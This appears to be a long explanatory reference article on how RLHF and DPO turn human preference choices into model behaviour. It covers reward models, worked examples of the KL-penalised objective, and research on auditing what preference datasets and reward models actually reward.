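# Auditable reasons for the behaviour of models trained on human feedback

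## How does human feedback shape a model, and what would count as an auditable reason?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a model of human preferences scores highly. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Before further training, it continues text rather than answering questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model trained with RLHF and related methods, answered in two sentences.

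Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. OpenAI applied it to general instruction-following in 2022 with InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. Developers now usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. They then train the model on preferences, and often follow this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

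Preferences are useful because most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But the model is usually trained on only the person's choice, without the reason for it, so anyone who later wants to explain the model's behaviour has to reconstruct the missing reasons.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the model produces two responses. Response A answers correctly in one line. Response B takes four paragraphs and wrongly says that water boils at a higher temperature there. An annotator, a person who judges model responses for training, reads both and picks A. The record of that judgement is called a preference pair. It contains two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator chose.

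*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

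The next step is to train a reward model, a network that learns from preference pairs to give any response a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of the two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at

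$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them.

If 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A, the fitted score gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. A gap of 0 would mean an even split, and a gap of 2 would mean that 88% choose A. Because only the gap matters, adding five points to both scores doesn't change the predicted choices. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift their reward model's scores to a convenient zero point before using them.

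The formula also assumes that anyone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, because it gives every response a single score. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert points out that real preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, and that they change over time and depend on how the question is framed. The reward model still fits a single scale to these preferences.

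### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that the developers are training. It starts as a copy of the reference model, the language model before preference training. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

Left to chase the score alone, the policy can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training tries to maximise

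$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, and average that over the responses the policy produces. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

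According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near a model that is already capable, preserves variety in its responses, and makes the problem mathematically well behaved. Another reason for the penalty is that the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for text resembling the responses that annotators judged, and those responses came from a model close to the reference.

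This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

We can simplify the boiling water example by assuming that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference model produces each half the time, that A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies A's share by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, and leaves B's unchanged. The policy then produces A in 7.4 out of every 8.4 cases, or about 88%. The table shows why training stops there rather than continuing until the policy always produces A.

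| How often the policy produces A | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would have produced A 73% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. At 0.5, B's share falls from 27% of annotators' choices to 12% of responses. At 0.1, the policy almost never produces B. The developer sets $\beta$ without input from annotators.

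The reference model matters as much as the reward. Suppose it had produced A only 10% of the time. With the same annotators, scores and penalty, training would then raise A to about 45%, and the policy would still give the wrong answer more often than the right one. The reference model, not the feedback, would be responsible for that. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the reference model supplies the prior and the exponential of the reward stands in for the evidence. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the trained policy will too, however high the reward.

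In practice, training only approaches this solution, so a given model may not fully match the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the objective from the algorithm used to optimise it, and treats proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, as one approximate method among others.

Papers also differ in whether a larger penalty parameter means a stronger or weaker penalty. In *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the penalty has weight $1/\gamma$ and the solution contains $e^{\gamma r}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty. If the 0.5 in the worked example were $\gamma$ instead of $\beta$, the policy would produce A 62% of the time instead of 88%. The InstructGPT paper uses $\gamma$ for something else, the weight on a term that continues training the model on its original training text.

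The RLHF Book reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the penalty, but Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a trend away from it among models that use software tools to work through long tasks. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 have no reference model. The exact solution above does not apply to training without the penalty.

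### Reading the reward back out of the policy

Since the formula turns rewards into probabilities, it can also turn probabilities into rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it in this way. For response A, leaving the prompt out of the notation, the result is

$$r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is the reward that would explain the change in a response's probability between the reference model and the policy. In the example, A's probability rose from 50% to 88%, giving an implicit reward of 0.28, and B's fell from 50% to 12%, giving −0.72. The gap between these rewards is 1, the same gap the reward model had learned from the annotators.

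Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices become probable. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

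Each pair pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, and it pushes harder when the implicit reward ranks them wrongly. At the start both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair pushes with the same force and the 73 pairs that favour A outweigh the 27 that favour B. As A's implicit reward rises above B's, the pairs favouring A push less and those favouring B push more. When the gap between the two rewards reaches 1, each pair favouring A pushes with a force of about 0.27 and each pair favouring B with about 0.73. The policy then stops changing, because 73 times 0.27 equals 27 times 0.73 and the pushes cancel.

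Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Developers quickly adopted DPO or variants of it for models including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

Anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour can compute an implicit reward for any response from the policy, its reference model and the value of $\beta$, even if the developer never built a reward model or will not share it. Because of the term that drops out, these rewards can be used to rank two responses to the same prompt, but not to show that an answer to one question received a higher reward than an answer to another.

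A higher implicit reward doesn't mean that training made a response more likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the probabilities of both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the gap is 1 if the chosen response drops to 37% of its former probability and the rejected one drops to 5% of its own. The lost probability goes to other responses, which annotators may never have seen.

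Even without these problems, an implicit reward restates what training changed. It gives the size and direction of the change, but not what about response A earned the reward.

### What the label leaves out

Imagine that two annotators each compare A with B. One picks A because it is correct and B is not. The other has not noticed the error and picks A because it is short. Both produce the same record:

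| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? | A | B |

These two rows are identical, so no training method can distinguish them. A reward model could fit both by rewarding accuracy, brevity, or some mixture of the two. What it rewards depends on the other pairs in the dataset, especially whether they include cases where the short answer is wrong, and on which pattern the network learns more easily. If the policy later gives curt answers to questions that need long ones, the annotator who cared about accuracy will have contributed to that unintentionally.

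A choice between two responses also doesn't show how strongly the annotator preferred one. The 73% in the example could mean that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 lean slightly towards A but would sometimes pick B. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns the same gap of 1 in both cases. Some interfaces do ask for strength of preference. Anthropic's early annotators rated each comparison on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Llama 2 was a partial exception, because Meta used the grades to set how wide a gap the reward model should leave between two responses. This preserves how much an annotator preferred a response, but not why they preferred it.

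Developers sometimes record part of the reason. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, annotators also marked whether a response made things up, ignored the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, among other things. Those marks would be very useful to an auditor, but the formula that trained the reward model uses only which response ranked above which. Written critiques would give even more information, and researchers have trained models on them, but they cost more to collect and few developers use them on a large scale.

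In some recent datasets, no one judged the responses. Lambert describes how the teams behind SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 took their chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected ones from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The label in such a pair records which model wrote each response. This method is reasonable because larger models usually write better answers, but that reason explains how the pairs were built, and there is no annotator's motive to find behind any particular label.

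### Four answers to "why did it do that?"

Suppose a user asks the trained model how to cook beans safely at high altitude, and it replies with one line when a careful cook would have wanted a paragraph. Someone who asks why the model gave that reply might want to know at least four different things, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

They might be asking what in training caused the behaviour. Perhaps short responses won a large share of the preference pairs, and the model learned to be brief. Researchers could test this claim about the model's history by training it again without those pairs, or with their labels reversed, and seeing whether the curtness goes away. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

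They might instead want the internal computation, which is what happens inside the network between the question and the one-line reply. This is hard to interpret because a model's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a small number of active features, many of which people can name, such as "this text is a recipe" or "the answer is ending". An active feature did not necessarily affect the reply, so researchers test whether it did with activation patching. They copy part of the internal state from one run of the model into another, for example from a prompt that got a long answer into the prompt about beans, and check whether the output changes. Researchers can also use an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original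 weights stay fixed. If preference training changed only the adapter, they can remove it and compare how the model behaves with and without that training.

A third answer is the model's self-report. A model asked why its answer was short might reply that the user seemed to be in a hurry. This explanation is easy to get and understand, but self-reports are often unreliable. The reply is itself a product of training, and annotators may have rewarded explanations that sound considerate. A self-report is faithful if it matches how the model behaves or decides, and grounded if the internal process it describes also produced the report. For example, a model could describe its habit of brevity correctly because its training text contained descriptions of terse chatbots. That report would be faithful but not grounded.

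Finally, the person may want to know whether a one-line reply was justified. The model's training history and circuitry do little to settle this. Undercooked kidney beans can make people ill, which counts against a curt reply whatever caused it. A behaviour can also be justified despite having a poor cause. Short answers might be what most users need even if annotators favoured them only because they were tired. Whether they are depends on facts about users and on value judgements, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the values.

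Much confusion about "explaining" these models comes from giving one of these answers to someone who asked for another. When a user complains that a model is curt, the developer might reply that annotators preferred curt responses. This gives a training cause, perhaps a true one, but doesn't defend the behaviour. The model might instead offer a sensible-sounding justification for brevity that may have nothing to do with what made it brief.

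### What makes a reason auditable

This reference uses its own definition of an auditable reason: an account of a behaviour that a person can understand, that identifies what made a difference, and that someone can check without trusting whoever gives it. The definition is deliberately demanding, and most existing explanations meet only part of it.

A complete copy of the model's weights, for instance, contains everything needed to reproduce the one-line reply, and anyone who has it can rerun the model. But it isn't an auditable reason, because no person can understand it. "The reward model gave the short reply a higher score" is easier to follow, names something that made a difference during training, and is easy to check for anyone with access to the reward model. However, it doesn't explain why the score was higher, because a score alone doesn't show whether brevity or accuracy raised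 it. The model's remark about a hurried user is the easiest to understand, but until someone tests it, the only evidence for it is the model's own statement.

A statement like this would be an auditable reason: "The model answers cooking questions in one line because shorter responses won in a particular group of 4,000 preference pairs; reversing those labels and repeating the training makes the answers longer." People can understand it, it identifies something that changes the behaviour, and another team with the data and enough computing power could repeat the experiment. An account of the model's internal computation could also qualify if it identified a feature that people can recognise and showed that suppressing it changes the reply. Each claim includes a prediction that an outsider could test and might find to be false.

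A reason can be auditable without being a good one. "It flatters users because annotators rewarded flattery" would be auditable if somebody had run the right tests, but it would be a reason to change the model. An audit can establish the facts behind a justification, such as whether the training data favoured what the developer says it favoured and whether the model does what the developer says it does. Whether the model should behave that way has to be argued afterwards.

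The checking condition depends more than the others on who is asking. A developer can retrain a model, inspect its internal state and reread the annotators' instructions. Outsiders usually can't do any of these, and often have only the finished model and a published statement of how the developer wants it to behave. Lambert's example of such a statement is OpenAI's Model Spec, but because companies carry out commercial RLHF in private, Lambert writes, the link from preference data to behaviour "stays largely unaudited".

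## What do the recorded choices show about why people chose?

Thousands of labels together can narrow down why annotators picked one response over another, though a single label doesn't show the reason. If annotators keep picking the response with bullet points, whatever the topic, the formatting probably influences their choices. Several preference datasets are public, so outsiders can look for such patterns. Most earlier studies chose a trait in advance, such as length or flattery, and tested whether annotators favoured it, so they could only find preferences that someone already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds candidate traits automatically, and applied it to seven datasets.

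### From pairs to named features

Movva and colleagues first used an OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For every preference pair, they subtracted response B's embedding from response A's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but in a form people can't read.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences instead of a language model's internal state, so no policy is involved. The autoencoder represents each difference as 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, a negative value means B has more, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish the two responses.

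At this stage a feature is only a number. To name it, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values and asked what distinguished the responses. A typical answer was "uses emojis". A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged which response in each of 300 other pairs fitted the description better. The team kept a description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values, which left about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset. The average correlation was 0.33, so the names are rough guides, and the team advises people to read the underlying pairs as well. The features were very similar when the team repeated the process on one dataset with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point.

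The labels come in only at the last step, which is a regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the gap between the responses is now calculated from a named feature and a word count. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and two responses are equally long and otherwise evenly matched, one standard deviation more of the feature raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. The regression includes length because annotators often favour longer responses. Without length, "gives detailed examples" could look popular only because detailed answers are long.

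### What the pairs can measure, and what annotators chose

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference concerns a feature that differs between the paired responses, so the labels could reveal what annotators think of it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts their choices. If every response about kidney beans in a dataset left out the warning to boil them properly, the labels couldn't show how much annotators cared about that warning.

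Two of the datasets show how much the differences between responses depend on who or what wrote them. The organisers of PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer can analyse how responses differ before paying anyone to label the pairs.

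Researchers already knew about some of the expressed preferences, such as annotators' preference for direct answers and structured formatting. But most are specific to one dataset, and some conflict, most clearly those about refusals. The table shows how a response's predicted chance of winning changes when it has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
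|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |

LMArena is a public website where people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF is also about safety. The LMArena feature covers refusals of any kind, and people might reasonably dislike being refused a harmless request, so the table alone doesn't prove a conflict. Movva and colleagues therefore read the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest. The losing response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, and the winning one often supplied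 the unsafe content. Someone who asks for an explicit story and gets one will probably vote for it.

To compare other preferences across five datasets, the team used GPT-5 mini to look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM annotators strongly disliked it. Developers often train a model on a mix of datasets, which can reward and punish the same trait.

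Annotators within a dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, writing a response in paragraphs instead of lists makes it 48 percentage points less likely to be chosen, the largest effect of any feature. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs.

### Reversing the labels

Movva and colleagues followed up the LMArena finding by swapping the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. With the original labels, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels swapped, it was right on 46.2%, a rise of 37 percentage points that they report as a 37% safety gain. Accuracy on the other subjects,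 including maths and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error.

This experiment comes close to giving an auditable reason for the reward model's behaviour, because it identifies a group of pairs and shows that changing their labels changes the result. It doesn't quite isolate the cause, because reversing a label both removes a preference against refusing and adds one in favour, so some of the gain may come from the added preferences. Deleting the pairs would separate the two effects. Movva and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the corrected reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer a chatbot would become.

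In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied both a preference dataset and a model trained on it. They used a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal state to find features that separated chosen from rejected responses in Dolci, an open dataset from the team behind Olmo 3. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci with DPO and measured which features became more common in its responses. Their predictions from the preference data accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes across the dataset, and 58% when made separately for particular kinds of prompt. In some pairs, for example, the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests than before.

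A feature can predict what a model will learn even if it had no part in any annotator's thinking. For instance, the Olmo 3 team built pairs from a large and a small model's responses, so the features in those pairs describe how the two models differ. Movva and colleagues note that they can't be sure their features influenced human annotators' choices, but that a model can learn a feature either way.

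### Compressing choices into principles

Another approach is to summarise a dataset as written rules. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a language model judges responses according to a list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), starting with the choices and looking for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones.

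Their algorithm prompts a language model with one pair at a time, along with the choice, to generate principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and labels which response it favours, or marks it as not relevant. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs, and ranks the rest by how many more choices they get right than wrong. The top few form the constitution. As a final test, a language model follows it to judge pairs that weren't used to write it.

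This test reveals little when applied to ordinary human choices. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with annotators about as often when asked only for the better response as when given a constitution, presumably because its training had already given it similar preferences. They therefore reversed all the labels in a dataset and repeated the test. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so in that case the principles must have contained information about the labels.

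The method also offers explanations for differences between groups. Earlier research on PRISM had found that annotators born in one region ranked Mistral 7B unusually high, but had not explained why. The constitutions that Findeis and colleagues generated for this group suggest that its members like concise answers. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only 30 pairs, too few to set any aside for testing. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that someone could pick whichever one supports a prejudice about the group.

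Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from their own method and the top ten principles from the other for each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not capture LMArena voters' dislike of refusals or their liking for headings and bold text. However, when they put both sets into one regression, 21 principles still added predictive information to the features, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the principles did better. The features tend to be narrow and the principles broad, so an auditor could usefully run both methods.

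### Are these the annotators' reasons?

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response said to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the planet. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But the regression gives the same number under both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need pairs in which the user had asked about sustainability. Otherwise, a reward model might learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

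This kind of confusion is more likely because the features describe only the responses. Bhalla and colleagues give refusals as an example. If refusals are common among chosen responses, an auditor has to look at the prompts to know whether annotators are rewarding models for refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones.

The features also leave much of the predictable pattern in people's choices unexplained. Movva and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, their features scored 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same choices scored 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, replacing the responses with embeddings lost about half of that improvement before the team extracted any features, so a better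 set of features from the same embeddings couldn't recover it.

More predictive features exist, but they are harder to understand. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied similar methods to the choices of three language models acting as judges. Features learned without the choices scored between 0.61 and 0.67, and in the most readable set, 18 of 32 had a description that passed a test. Features learned using the choices scored higher, between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of 32 had such a description.

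Movva and colleagues' analysis leaves out correctness. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They would probably have removed the question about water boiling on a mountain too, so they could not have identified the annotator who chose the short response because it was correct. Their regression controls for brevity, which was the other annotator's reason. Even on factual questions, an annotator who wants the correct answer may be influenced by how a response is worded. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that people are more likely to believe a confidently worded statement.

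The most direct way to check why annotators chose a response is to ask them. Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down their reasons, which Movva and colleagues hadn't used to build their features. They had GPT-5 compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active in each pair of responses. The explanations mentioned at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The test was lenient in one respect, because GPT-5 counted a match whenever the annotator mentioned the same trait, even if they disliked it.

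Annotators can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found something similar with chatbot responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs, and for four of these, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to point out 91% of the swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped response, which called Lucifer a planet. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so such explanations have some value. But the 60.4% match is better evidence that the features capture the reasons annotators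 give than that they capture what led to the choices.

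## What does the reward model learn from those choices?

Developers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on preference pairs. The scores can therefore reflect the base model's earlier training as well as the annotators' choices. The big AI companies rarely release their reward models, so researchers mostly study open ones from universities and small developers.

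### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can use a reward model to score every possible answer to a question if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Their method, exhaustive token search, starts with a prompt that invites a value judgement: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each response is a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 2 about 256,000. The team scored every token as a response to the prompt and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so they did not have to guess in advance which answers might be interesting. They limited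 responses to one token because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

The table shows some of the extremes for two reward models from the same developer.

| | Built on Gemma 2 | Built on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

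("Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

Christian and colleagues also compared the ten reward models with EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million such choices. A typical reward model ranks two random topics in the same order as the visitors roughly 65% of the time. Two reward models agree roughly 78% of the time, so developers can't assume that one will do as well as another.

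Some of the widest gaps between people and reward models concerned sex and identity. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" at about 200th out of more than 7,000 topics, while the reward models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. The visitors probably don't represent the public, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear mostly in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward model learned to penalise the word instead of the hatred. They didn't check this against the training data, but it fits one of their results. When they searched for answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. A low score on both suggests that the reward model penalises any mention of the group.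 Annotators who rejected antisemitic responses could have caused this unintentionally.

The evidence for a bias towards common words is more mixed. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The base model is a likely source of the remaining effect, since annotators have no obvious reason to reward a word for being common.

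### Values from before the feedback

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad concerns. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

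For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the scores depend on what the words mean as answers. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), and two bell curves that far apart still overlap by about 84%.

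The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, so Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based ones.

A dictionary of moral terms gave less clear results. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect the words more than the values.

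To find where the split between agency and communion came from, Christian and colleagues went back to the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured how probable each model made 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same split both in the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions and in the versions from before that training.

They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. DPO's implicit reward compares a policy with its reference model, but the formula works for other pairs of models too. If Gemma is the reference model and Llama the policy, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities shows which answers a reward would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that very improbable tokens can have huge ratios. A token that Gemma produces once in a trillion answers and Llama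 once in a million gets 13.8, although users will almost never see it. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The rare token now scores about 0.000007, while a word that Gemma produces 30% of the time and Llama 60% scores 0.31. Of the about 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

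### How much feedback it takes to change them

Published reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-trained versions of the same small Llama and Gemma models, gave both the same preference pairs and settings, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing.

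The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000.

That number may not apply to other models. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either of the others. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. The controlled runs trained only adapters, so training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

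Part of the reward therefore doesn't come from the annotators. If two reward models learn from identical choices and one scores "freedom" above "love" while the other does the opposite, the choices can't explain the difference. An auditor told that a response scored highly "because people preferred it" could test that explanation by training a second reward model from a different base model on the same pairs. If the two reward models disagree about the response, the explanation is incomplete. Agreement would support the explanation only weakly, because the two base models may have learned the same bias from similar text.

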